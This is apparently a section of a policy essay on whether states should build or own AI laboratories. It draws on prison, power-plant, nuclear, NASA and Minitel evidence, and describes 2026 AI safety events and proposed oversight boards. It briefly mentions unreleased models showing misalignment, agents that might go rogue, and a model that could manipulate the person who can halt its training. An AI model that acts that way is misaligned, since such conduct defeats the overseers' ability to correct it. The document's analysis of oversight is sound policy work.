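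Lockwood suggests a more practical way for governments to get involved. The US Department of Energy already pays outside organizations to run its national laboratories, and works with technology companies to build the laboratories' supercomputers. Much of the software for training AI models is open source, so a government can use and help improve it. A public AI laboratory run by a contractor might hire more easily than a ministry. But if it depended on a leading AI company for its staff or its model, it could hardly threaten to take that company's customers.

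*Build AI by the People, for the People* considers a similar objection, that the government could license private models instead. It replies that a license would not let the public see or control how companies train their models. This is a good reason for the government to have some expertise, though inspectors might get much of the same information without building a competing model.

A government that runs its own model could also control what the model tells people. Officials might make it avoid embarrassing subjects or favor their side in an election. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* proposes that a transparent and accountable agency run the model. The earlier essay argues that technology companies have proved less trustworthy than the government. Lockwood replies that the government has its own conflicts of interest and that powerful people can influence it too.

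Users who distrust a public model can use a private one instead, which limits the government's control unless schools and public agencies have to use the public model. But distrust also reduces the pressure on private companies. If some users in the earlier example value the public model at 60 instead of 80 because they suspect political interference, the share of them who would switch to it falls from 60% to 20%.

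## Whether a state developer would take more care

A public AI model might make private companies behave better or worse, but it could also be dangerous itself. The Fifth Generation project, Quaero and Minitel provide almost no evidence about how careful a state developer would be, because a logic computer, a search engine and a home terminal could not cause a catastrophe. Better evidence comes from hazardous work that governments have done themselves, such as running power plants and launching people into space.

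### Why a state might be more careful, or less

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent a very large accident. Suppose an AI company could save $3 billion by skipping some tests, but this would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing the public $1 trillion. The added expected harm is $10 billion, so society is better off if the company runs the tests. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and its shareholders gain at least $2 billion on average if it skips the tests. A government that counted all the harm to its citizens would pay for the tests.

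A state laboratory also has no shareholders and can wait longer for revenue. It can get help from the security services. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models.

However, the officials in charge wouldn't personally pay for a trillion-dollar accident either. A minister might worry more about a delay that voters will notice this year than about an accident that probably won't happen before the next election. Secrecy could make this worse, because the staff of a classified project can't easily warn outsiders. The state may also want AI for weapons or surveillance, and it would have to enforce its own safety rules on itself.

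### A model of cutting corners

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. In their model, the manager of a prison, for example, can work on two kinds of ideas. Some save money but usually lower quality, and others raise quality. No contract can cover every aspect of quality, so a contractor can cut some corners without breaking it. The benefit to society and the cost to the manager are

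B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

The manager puts effort *e* into saving money and effort *i* into raising quality. Effort *e* saves *c(e)* in money but lowers quality by *b(e)*. *β(i)* is the gain from better quality, minus the cost of providing it. *B*₀ and *C*₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service.

A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps everything it saves. To be paid for better quality, it has to bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality, and gets a smaller share of the gain from either, because the government could hire someone else to carry out part of the idea.

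Suppose a replacement could deliver half of the gain from any idea. The public employee can then bargain only over the other half and ends up with a quarter of the total. The table applies this to invented figures for an AI laboratory, in millions of dollars.

| Idea | Effort it takes | Private contractor's gain | Public employee's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop some routine tests: saves 10, does 8 of harm | 3 | 7 | −2.5 | −1 |
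| Invent a better test: worth 12 after its costs | 4 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| Drop a vital test: saves 10, does 30 of harm | 3 | 7 | −3 | −23 |

If only the first two ideas are available, the contractor pursues both, and society gains 7 overall. The public employee pursues neither, so society gains nothing. Private ownership is better here, even though the contractor cuts corners. But if the contractor can also drop a vital test, society loses 16 overall, and public ownership is better.

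Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cut never outweighs the money it saves, which excludes cases like the vital test. They acknowledge that real contractors might make cuts that break this assumption. For dangerous AI, these are the most important cases, so the model supports public ownership more strongly here than for most services.

Public ownership prevents the harmful cut only because the government can refuse to approve it, so officials have to understand the danger and want to prevent it. Hart and colleagues also consider self-interested politicians, who might privatize a service in return for a bribe or keep it public to provide jobs for their supporters, and neither motive has much to do with safety.

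Competition can also correct a contractor's incentives if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, but users of AI can seldom judge its safety.

Hart and colleagues found little systematic evidence on prison quality. In one comparison, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, while two public prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly and thought different reporting practices might explain the gap. National accreditation standards did not settle questions about quality, because they mostly required written procedures without specifying what those procedures had to achieve.

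### Public plants and environmental law

American environmental law allows a much larger comparison because it applies to both public and private facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) examined how well 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals followed the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and how well 4,277 water utilities followed the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

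Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for the size of each plant or utility, past violations, local conditions such as poverty, and differences between states and years. The percentages below are relative differences, not percentage points.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violations | 20% more | Yes |
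| Too much contamination, or missing treatment, in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failing to test drinking water or report on it properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Konisky and Teodoro give several reasons why a public body might comply less with regulations than a company. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the head of a public agency has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a public waterworks falls on the same people the regulator wants to protect, and the regulator can hardly close the town's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the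 environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

The gaps are modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking clean-air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance by only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public hospitals and utilities may also work under harder conditions that the study didn't fully adjust for.

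Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a public body will be more careful because it doesn't seek profit. The gap in testing and reporting is the most worrying for AI, because if a state laboratory neglected its tests in the same way, ministers and the public might not learn that a model was dangerous. Konisky and Teodoro also consider testing and reporting a better measure of management than contamination, which depends partly on the local water source.

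### Nuclear plants after a sale

Around 2000, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that competed in the electricity market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared how the safety records of the sold reactors and the others changed over time. This controls for nationwide trends and lasting differences between reactors.

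Safety did not get worse, and by several measures it improved. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a reactor earned large profits, but only while it was running.

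Later research casts doubt on the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of the earlier research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 made the effect statistically insignificant. The safest conclusion is that the sales did no visible harm.

Even that conclusion has limited value for AI. The sellers were regulated utilities rather than government agencies, so Hausman was mainly testing the effect of market prices. The data contained only smaller incidents, so Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Hausman also thinks the result depended on a strong regulator that could shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner might keep a dangerous reactor running to earn more.

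An AI company has the same reason to be careful only if unsafe behavior stops its sales. A regulator that could take a model off the market after a serious incident would give it that reason.

Governments can also change managers' incentives without privatization. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites a study of Indian states that transferred their coal plants to separate state-owned companies. Unplanned shutdowns fell by 25%. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but the result suggests that a public laboratory with its own management might perform differently from one inside a ministry.

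### Deadlines at NASA

NASA had no shareholders but still came under pressure to hurry. In 1982 President Reagan instructed it to make the space shuttle fully operational and cost-effective. More flights would make each one cheaper, so NASA considered early on launching one every week, and in 1985 it still projected 24 a year by 1990. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

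The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had struggled to manage even nine flights in 1985. Overtime reached almost 28% in some departments at the Kennedy Space Center, and many contract workers worked at least 72 hours a week. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a dangerous loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to launch. Crews scheduled to fly later that year would have had much less time to train than they needed.

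NASA also added a senator and a congressman to flights at short notice. A late change to the crew of the congressman's flight forced NASA to move another crew member to Challenger's final mission three months before launch.

The decision to launch Challenger was based on incomplete and sometimes misleading information. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident criticized a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers. It also concluded that the need to fly often and on time "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

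NASA behaved partly like a business because it had promised launches to satellite owners. A state AI laboratory that sold nothing would avoid that pressure. But NASA had also promised the president and Congress that spaceflight would become routine, and an AI laboratory would probably have to make ambitious promises to get its budget. One accident can't show that public agencies rush more than companies do, but it does show that an agency without shareholders can still face deadlines.

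### Building and policing

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission supported the new nuclear industry with money and research, and also wrote the rules to protect the public. *Book Review*, an essay about a history of nuclear power, calls this a "dual mandate". If the commission set strict rules, it slowed the industry it was supposed to help.

*Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Energy Demand While Combating Global Warming* (Andersen, 2026) describes how Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation of commercial plants in January 1975. The Department of Energy now handles nuclear weapons and the promotion of nuclear energy.

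The reform did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But Andersen, a lawyer who has worked for several federal agencies, thinks the country has had an enviable nuclear safety record since then. An owner now has to convince the NRC that a reactor can operate without undue risk to the public.

The NRC is still part of a government that wants more nuclear power. In 2026, it was considering looser limits on workers' and the public's radiation exposure after an executive order required a "wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance", according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026). Supporters said the changes would be good for the industry, while a steelworkers' union called them dangerous.

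An AI regulator would have a harder job if the government also owned the leading laboratory. To stop an unsafe model, it would have to delay a project that the president or prime minister had personally promised to deliver. A separate budget and staff would help, but the same politicians would still appoint the regulator's leaders and write its rules.

### How AI companies behaved in 2026

Competition didn't stop OpenAI from pausing AI training for two weeks. The company announced on 18 August 2026 that it had done so, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. It also introduced automated monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

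OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they behaved in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

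Both companies also took steps such as slowing the release of some models or giving them to selected partners first, Axios reports. OpenAI probably lost some time against its competitors by pausing, so it gave up at least a little commercial advantage for safety. But the pause was voluntary and lasted only two weeks.

Outsiders also examined the companies' work. In February and March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review.

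Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. It covered misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for the other two risks.

Private developers have a mixed record. Anthropic let outsiders criticize its safety argument in public, which a classified state project probably would not do. But METR, an outside reviewer, could only give its opinion and could not make the company stop.

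The law provides part of the pressure to publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses severe risks under Californian and European law. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only inside the company. Such laws share a weakness with the American prison standards, in that a company can publish a thorough procedure and still make a bad decision. A state laboratory might face even less pressure if regulators were as reluctant to punish it as they are to fine public power plants.

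No public developer can yet be fairly compared with the leading private ones. The Swiss model Apertus is so far behind the leading private models that its developers haven't had to make the decisions OpenAI faced. Its training data and methods are open, which is useful, but no one can tell from them whether a more powerful version would help a criminal attack a hospital's computers. A public laboratory would provide much better evidence if it published how it tested for such abilities, what it found, and whether it ever delayed a release because of the results.

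### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the US military could use Claude, the AI model Anthropic already supplied for classified work. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The disagreement was mainly about whether a supplier could forbid a use that the government considered lawful and necessary.

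Later in the year the government took a stricter line and temporarily restricted access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review notes that nobody had clear authority to settle the disagreement, and officials seem to have improvised the process.

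The American government thus wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI and, at least in this case, tighter limits on everyone else's. A state laboratory might do the same, protecting its models well against theft and refusing to help criminals while allowing ministries to use them for surveillance or weapons. People who worry mainly about terrorists might consider this an improvement, but those who worry about a government turning AI against its own citizens would consider it more dangerous than the present arrangement, in which a company can refuse.

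The dispute involved only one government and one company, and much of what happened is still secret. It was about deliberate uses rather than accidents, so it is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon would test a model carefully. A laboratory run by several European countries for science and public services might have different priorities, but its founding agreement would have to deal with military use, because any member with an army could eventually ask for it.

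### Safeguards for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should bring its most advanced AI work into one government project, but proposes rules to make such a project safer. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever they saw any sign of certain dangerous abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

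Any technical employee could stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated person. That person would avoid all contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior staff would have to approve longer pauses, and a board would make the final decision.

The board would consist of civilian technical experts and have legal powers from Congress. Before the project trained a model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, the staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step was safe. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. A separate team would estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks wouldn't also be measuring them.

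Employees of the AI project who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal to a panel, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the disagreement. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting a representative speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using similar channels in government.

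Some of these rules would address what went wrong before the Challenger launch. Senior managers would be more likely to learn of problems if engineers could stop the work themselves and the board had to see the evidence. But the rules would not remove the pressure to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that nobody will be able to write a convincing safety case for some very advanced models before training them, so the project would probably have to pause. If its purpose was to beat China, its leaders would have to accept a delay just when they most feared falling behind.

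The board's independence would therefore matter more than the wording of the rules. The board would offer little protection if a president could replace members who voted to pause, or if Congress could exempt the project as it exempted the Tellico Dam. Fixed terms would make members harder to replace, and outside evaluators with security clearance could at least warn Congress before it made an exemption.

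Most of these safeguards don't require public ownership. OpenAI's monitoring rules already resemble the proposed emergency pauses, and a law could require private companies to accept outside boards and safety cases. Shleifer's *State versus Private Ownership* argues that governments can often achieve social goals in public services through contracts and regulation while leaving ownership private. Contracts and regulation are harder to use when regulators can't say exactly what a safe product is, but a government with that problem would also struggle to tell its own laboratory what to do.

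One advantage of a single national project is that it could set a limit on dangerous abilities without the risk that a less careful domestic company would ignore it. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project would not need such an exception for domestic rivals, although it might still want one for foreign rivals.

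### The call to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic

Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a different route to public control in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They want the government to take over the two companies if they fail financially, and to keep their technology available to the public. They published the proposal in August 2026, when investors had begun to question whether the leading AI companies would ever make lasting profits.

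Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Publicly managed laboratories would develop the models, with oversight from Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the computers, much as some run electricity and water supplies. Schneier and Sanders argue that the laboratories could then stop repeating one another's expensive training runs, give up the pursuit of AGI, and concentrate on making AI useful.

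If that happened, the companies would have less reason to hurry. But a public owner wouldn't necessarily give up on AGI. The commission that advises Congress on China wanted a government program in order to reach AGI first. Nationalizing two companies would also leave Google and the Chinese developers free to continue, so the new laboratories could still be in a race.

Losing staff could harm safety as well as performance. Schneier and Sanders want researchers' pay to follow civil service rules, and accept that anyone dissatisfied can leave. The people who know the models' weaknesses best might be among the first to get better offers. A government that took over a bankrupt company would need to keep enough of them to run it safely from the first day, which might mean paying them more than their plan allows.

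Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, but they don't provide evidence that these laboratories test their models more carefully than companies do.

Schneier and Sanders think a half share would give the government a financial temptation to weaken regulation. Full ownership without a profit motive would remove that temptation, but the government would still want to avoid the embarrassment of closing its own laboratory. The plan would be safer if a separate agency licensed the models and the laboratories had no say in that agency's budget.

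Formal nationalization doesn't seem close. The Cairo Review considers the government more likely to gradually demand more information, earlier access and some control over releases, while leaving the companies privately owned. It expects a full takeover only after a crisis or if these measures fail. Such a takeover might happen quickly, with security officials in charge and little time to set up the board or the separate regulator.

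Any takeover law would also need to address military use. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a private company with other customers. The head of a federal laboratory who refused could lose the job, unless Congress had written the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into the law that created the laboratory.

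## Minitel and the power of a state that runs the network

A state can also control private companies without owning them, as France did with Minitel for almost thirty years. Thousands of private firms sold services on the network, and the government's telephone administration decided which could join, what they could charge and how they had to behave.

### How Minitel worked

In 1974 only 12% of French homes had a telephone, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), and the government began a program to add 14 million lines in seven years. In 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc's report to President Giscard d'Estaing, *The Computerization of Society*, recommended combining the new telephone network with computers. The telephone administration was already testing such a system, which launched publicly in 1983.

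Minitel was the name of the terminal, a small box with a keyboard and a black-and-white screen, but people came to use it for the whole system. A user dialed a local gateway and typed a short code, such as 3615 SNCF for the national railway. The gateway then connected the user to the railway's own computer over Transpac, a public data network.

Few people would have bought a terminal while there was little to do with it, and few companies would have created services for a network with few users. The administration solved this problem by lending terminals to telephone subscribers for free. It also put the telephone directory online and announced that it would stop printing the paper one. In *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, Hart (1988) considers the free terminals probably the most important reason for Minitel's success. The simplest model cost the administration about 1,000 francs ($140)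 at the end of 1985, nearly three times the price it had expected in 1977.

A billing system called the kiosk attracted the companies. Users paid for their connection time through their telephone bill, and the administration kept about a third and passed the rest to the service provider. Providers did not have to send bills or know who their customers were.

Demand grew so fast that Transpac failed in June 1985. People came home from work, could not get through and kept redialing, which overloaded the network's switches. The administration had to slow terminal deliveries while it added capacity.

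| Year | Terminals distributed | Services | Hours of use, without the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.9 million | 1,889 | not available |
| 1987 | 3.4 million | 7,196 | 52 million |
| 1989 | 5.1 million | 12,377 | 70 million |
| 1993 | 6.5 million | 23,227 | 90 million |
| 1997 | 6.2 million | 25,201 | 83 million |

France Télécom, as the administration became known, estimated that 17 million people were using Minitel in 1997. It closed the system on 30 June 2012, according to History of Information's *The Minitel*. Verdict's *Europe needs its own Silicon Valley* reports that 810,000 terminals were still in operation that year.

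### Whether Minitel failed

At home, Minitel did far better than the Fifth Generation machines or Quaero. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through it, compared with 800,000 American households that bought something over the Internet. *Technology and the State*, a study of French innovation policy, lists Minitel among France's postwar industrial achievements, along with Airbus. The list also includes Concorde, which failed commercially, so a project evidently did not have to be a commercial success to be included.

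Britain and Germany had systems similar to Minitel, Prestel and BTX, which attracted much less interest. Both kept all their content on central computers, whereas French companies hosted their services on their own computers. Hart blames the weaker results abroad on high entry costs for users and providers. The British and German systems were also public projects, so Minitel's design explains its success better than state sponsorship does.

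The French planners also wanted to earn back the investment by selling the terminals, software and standards abroad, but they largely failed. Only a few countries, including Greece, Israel and China, adopted the French standard. The OECD's figures for foreign use in 1994 range from 231,000 to 1.4 million hours, and even the higher figure is less than 2% of French use. Most of the services were in French and made for French customers, and the foreign partners did not copy the measures that had built up supply and demand in France.

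Minitel's planners also hoped that service providers would buy French computers. Many providers wanted machines that ran Unix, an operating system developed at AT&T, and the French manufacturer Groupe Bull did not offer enough support for it. They often bought from the American firms AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments instead, so a program meant to reduce dependence on American firms gave them more business in France.

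It is harder to tell whether Minitel paid for itself. In 1989 a government inspector reported that it was not breaking even. The minister responsible, Paul Quilès, replied that it had generated about 5 billion francs of value in 1988. But his figure included the extra revenue of the companies that made the terminals. The state was their main customer, so some of this benefit was public spending.

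At Hart's price, the 5 million terminals that the administration gave away by 1991 would have cost about 5 billion francs. The kiosk brought France Télécom roughly 22 billion francs from 1990 to 1997, before running costs. That probably covered the terminals, but not necessarily the network and everything else, which one critic estimated at tens of billions of francs. The researchers Housel and Davidson, whom the OECD cites, thought Minitel could not have started without subsidies from ordinary telephone calls.

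Minitel was therefore a successful public service that missed its main industrial aims. Judged by its exports, it was a failed champion program, but millions of people used it for years.

### Open services on a closed network

In *Minitel* (IEEE Spectrum, 2017), Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll defend the system as "a public platform for private innovation". Providers could use any computer whose output followed the telephone administration's published guidelines, and the network did not favor any service. They compare the kiosk to Apple's app store, which also collects payments for thousands of small companies and keeps a share.

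Veronique de Rugy, a researcher at an American free-market institute, gives the opposite view in National Review's *Ten-Year Anniversary of Minitel's End Offers a Reminder of the Limits*. She cites Benjamin Bayart, a former head of France's oldest Internet provider, who complained that anyone with an idea for a service had to ask France Télécom for permission. She also objects that the French paid for Minitel twice, through their taxes and their telephone bills. Much of the subsidy seems to have come from telephone charges rather than taxes, but the objection still applies to telephone subscribers who never used Minitel.

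De Rugy concedes that Minitel "wasn't a total failure" but thinks it stagnated, whereas the iPhone kept improving. The comparison is harsh, because the iPhone appeared 24 years after Minitel. It also undermines Bayart's explanation, since Apple requires developers to get permission too.

Mailland and Driscoll mostly describe Minitel's services, while their critics mostly describe the network and the terminals. The number of services grew more than tenfold between 1985 and 1997, but the standard terminal remained slow and black-and-white, with no links between pages and no way to save them. Companies could add services, but only France Télécom could decide when to upgrade the system. The OECD is inconsistent about whether this control made Minitel "proprietary", using the word in its main text but describing Minitel as the opposite in its closing comparison with the Internet.

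France Télécom had little reason to hurry, because it had no competitor and had already paid for millions of terminals. The kiosk also paid providers more the longer users stayed connected, so a slow, complicated service could bring in more money than a quick one.

Some French writers think the real mistake was abandoning the national model. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* (2023), the Internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim blames members of the French business elite who became enthusiastic about the Internet in the 1990s. They attacked Minitel and called for France to join the global network immediately, without checking whether French telecommunications companies could survive there.

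But the French state was slow to adopt the Internet. When Lionel Jospin became prime minister in 1997, almost nobody in the ministries used e-mail, and La Villette, the national technology showplace in Paris, had banned the Internet from its displays. In 1998, France Télécom was still developing a new Minitel that could connect to the Internet. Krim is more persuasive about the decline of French manufacturers such as Alcatel and Thomson, but keeping Minitel would hardly have saved them, because so few foreigners wanted it. Krim also accepts that the old system was closed, and that manufacturers, standards bodies and telephone companies planned its innovations in advance.

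Interest in learning from Minitel has returned amid Europe's current disputes with the United States over technology. *If France could lead the world with Minitel in the 1980s* (2026), a column in The Guardian, praised the postwar French state for developing technology that served a collective purpose, and drew a lesson for the European Union. Minitel's record supports the case for a good public service, but it is not evidence that such a service would keep up with foreign rivals.

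### Whether it delayed the Internet

In August 1997 Jospin warned that Minitel could hold back newer technology. A computer with a modem cost about 10,000 francs, and a household that could already book trains and check its bank balance on a free terminal had less reason to buy one. French service companies were also reluctant to switch. The head of their trade association said most wanted to keep Minitel's payment system and the protection it gave them from foreign competition.

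Home computer ownership fits this explanation. Between 1990 and 1995, the share of homes with a computer rose from 15% to 25.5% in the United States, but only from 11% to 14.3% in France. France was already behind in 1990, and the gap widened while Minitel was at its most popular.

However, Italy had about the same share as France in 1995, and Spain had less, although neither country had a service nearly as successful as Minitel. Income, language and the price of telephone calls may also have mattered. In a 1997 France Télécom survey, 75% of French providers had a website or were planning one, even though 62% expected to make no money on the Internet.

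*Technological national learning in France* (Benghozi and Licoppe, 2003) argues that France's early lead in electronic commerce, rather than France Télécom's monopoly, slowed the country's Internet economy. The two causes are hard to separate because the monopoly helped create the lead. The monopoly allowed the administration to subsidize terminals from telephone charges and to bill every user in the country.

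Minitel probably delayed home use of the Internet, perhaps by a few years, though nobody can work out the exact delay by comparing countries. But it also let French people shop, bank and chat online about a decade before most Americans could.

### Who could sell on Minitel, and at what price

Every connection between a user and a service went through Transpac. This let the telephone administration measure connection time for billing, but also meant the state had to approve each provider's computer.

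The administration made approval fairly easy for many services, but newspaper publishers, who feared the competition, successfully lobbied to restrict the consumer kiosk to the press. Other entrepreneurs got around the rule by printing fake newspapers, known as the "ghost press", or by buying access from someone who already had it. The administration usually let them in and took its share of their revenue.

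The state also controlled prices. A provider could choose among several rates, each with its own access number, but could not set a different one. The basic consumer rate was 22 francs an hour, the main rate for entertainment was 50 to 75, and professional databases could cost more than 500.

Users had more power than providers in at least one dispute. In late 1984 engineers added a feature that saved the last page a user had visited so they could return to it after an interruption. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, about 3,000 users returned their terminals, and the administration soon removed the feature.

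### The adult chat lines

By 1987 people were spending 2 million hours a month on adult chat services, about half of all consumer use. Providers employed staff, often young men pretending to be women, to keep customers talking for as long as possible. Members of parliament and the press complained, and the telecommunications minister said it was immoral to spend billions of public money on a network that made a few such services rich.

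Statutes gave the government little power over online services. As late as July 1988, a Paris court found that no statute allowed it to punish the director of an online service. The telephone administration could still act against providers, because every provider depended on a contract with it.

France Télécom rewrote the standard contract in 1987 and canceled all 3,500 existing contracts early the next year, according to a minister's reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 5275*). Providers that wanted to stay had to identify themselves to users, monitor what appeared on the public parts of their services, and stop advertising pornography. By the end of August, providers had let about 1,000 contracts lapse. France Télécom also sent about 500 formal warnings.

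In about eight months, the state made a whole industry accept new rules or leave. No other episode in the three programs shows a state gaining so much governance leverage so quickly. But the inspectors mainly checked identification and advertising, which were easy to see. An operator that wanted to control dangerous uses of AI in the same way would first have to detect them, often in private conversations.

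The chat lines also survived. Their share of consumer use fell from 35% in 1988 to 27% in 1992, but they remained the largest category apart from the directory. In 1992 a court ordered France Télécom to disconnect two services it had already warned, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 60834*. France Télécom earned money from every minute on the chat lines, so it had a financial reason to be lenient, and the state was again policing a business it profited from.

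### What providers could do about it

From October 1987, providers had some protection because France Télécom had to consult an advisory committee before ending a contract for misconduct. The committee had about fifteen members from the press, service companies and user associations. France Télécom did not have to follow the committee's advice, but a provider could challenge the final decision in court.

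By January 1990 only one provider had taken a case to the committee, according to an article from France Télécom's magazine that appears in Histelfrance's *Les sages du Minitel* (2025). The committee's secretary thought disputes were rare. Providers may also have seen little point in appealing to a body that could only give advice.

Mailland and Driscoll point out that private American networks of the time could exclude anyone they chose, while Minitel's administrators could be sued for acting arbitrarily. The ability to sue was a real advantage, but a 1998 case shows that it was hard to use against selective enforcement.

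Production Multimédia ran a Minitel service that it described as a guide to discounts. France Télécom's staff found that users who pressed the star key could order videos and CD-ROMs and pay for them through connection time, which the contract prohibited. France Télécom asked the committee to approve ending the contract without first warning the company, which was allowed in urgent cases of obvious dishonesty.

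The company replied that France Télécom was treating it unfairly. Services hosted by France Télécom's own subsidiaries charged by the minute while users ordered official documents, which arrived by fax or post. Production Multimédia took its complaint to the new telecommunications regulator, the Autorité de régulation des télécommunications. The regulator ruled in *Décision n° 98-940* (1998) that it had no power to hear the case because the dispute concerned rules of conduct, not the technical or financial terms of access.

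The advisory committee had declared earlier that year that it could not rule on discrimination or on how France Télécom decided whom to investigate. Another provider, Audiopresse, made a similar complaint about its adult telephone lines, which came under the same committee. It alleged that France Télécom pursued some services over their advertising and ignored others with similar advertisements, according to the Autorité de régulation des télécommunications' *Décision n° 98-704* (1998). These allegations don't prove that France Télécom was biased, but a provider who suspected bias could get a ruling only from an ordinary court, and a small company might not be able to afford to sue.

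### Transpac and Cyclades

France had much less control over how computer networks developed elsewhere. In November 1971 the engineer Louis Pouzin took charge of creating France's first computer network, Cyclades. He soon visited the developers of Arpanet, the American military research network that led to the Internet, according to History of Computer Communications' *CYCLADES Network and Louis Pouzin 1971*. The project moved into IRIA, a state computing institute founded under the Calcul Plan. IRIA's main interests lay elsewhere, but Pouzin later suggested that the project went there simply because the institute had office space, according to Russell and Schafer's *In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet*.

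Cyclades divided data into small packets called datagrams, each of which carried its destination address and could take its own route. The computers at either end put the packets back in order and dealt with any that went missing. Transpac instead used "virtual circuits", in which the network set up a connection first and kept the packets in order itself. Virtual circuits suited a telephone company because they let it promise reliable service and charge for each connection. Datagrams gave more control to the people who ran the computers.

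According to *Mapping A French Internet Experience* (Paloque-Bergès, 2017), the French government chose Transpac in 1978 to make the country's telecommunications engineering more competitive internationally. By 1979 the authorities had cut Cyclades's funding and split up Pouzin's team. But the American researchers Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn had already adopted the datagram for what became the Internet. Kahn later cited the Fifth Generation project when he asked for more money for American computing.

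So a French idea helped shape the Internet after the French state had stopped supporting the people behind it. Choosing Transpac was still reasonable at the time, since Minitel could not have worked the same way without it. French researchers also did much of the work on X.25, the international standard Transpac used, so France had influence over the standards telephone companies agreed on among themselves. The Internet's standards eventually displaced these.

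Some French researchers had preferred the alternative from the start. National telephone companies banned the automatic-dialing modems that computers needed to call each other, but a Dutch computer scientist handed some out at a 1982 conference in Paris. French researchers used them to build Fnet, an unofficial network that ran over the state's telephone lines and had links to the rest of Europe and the United States.

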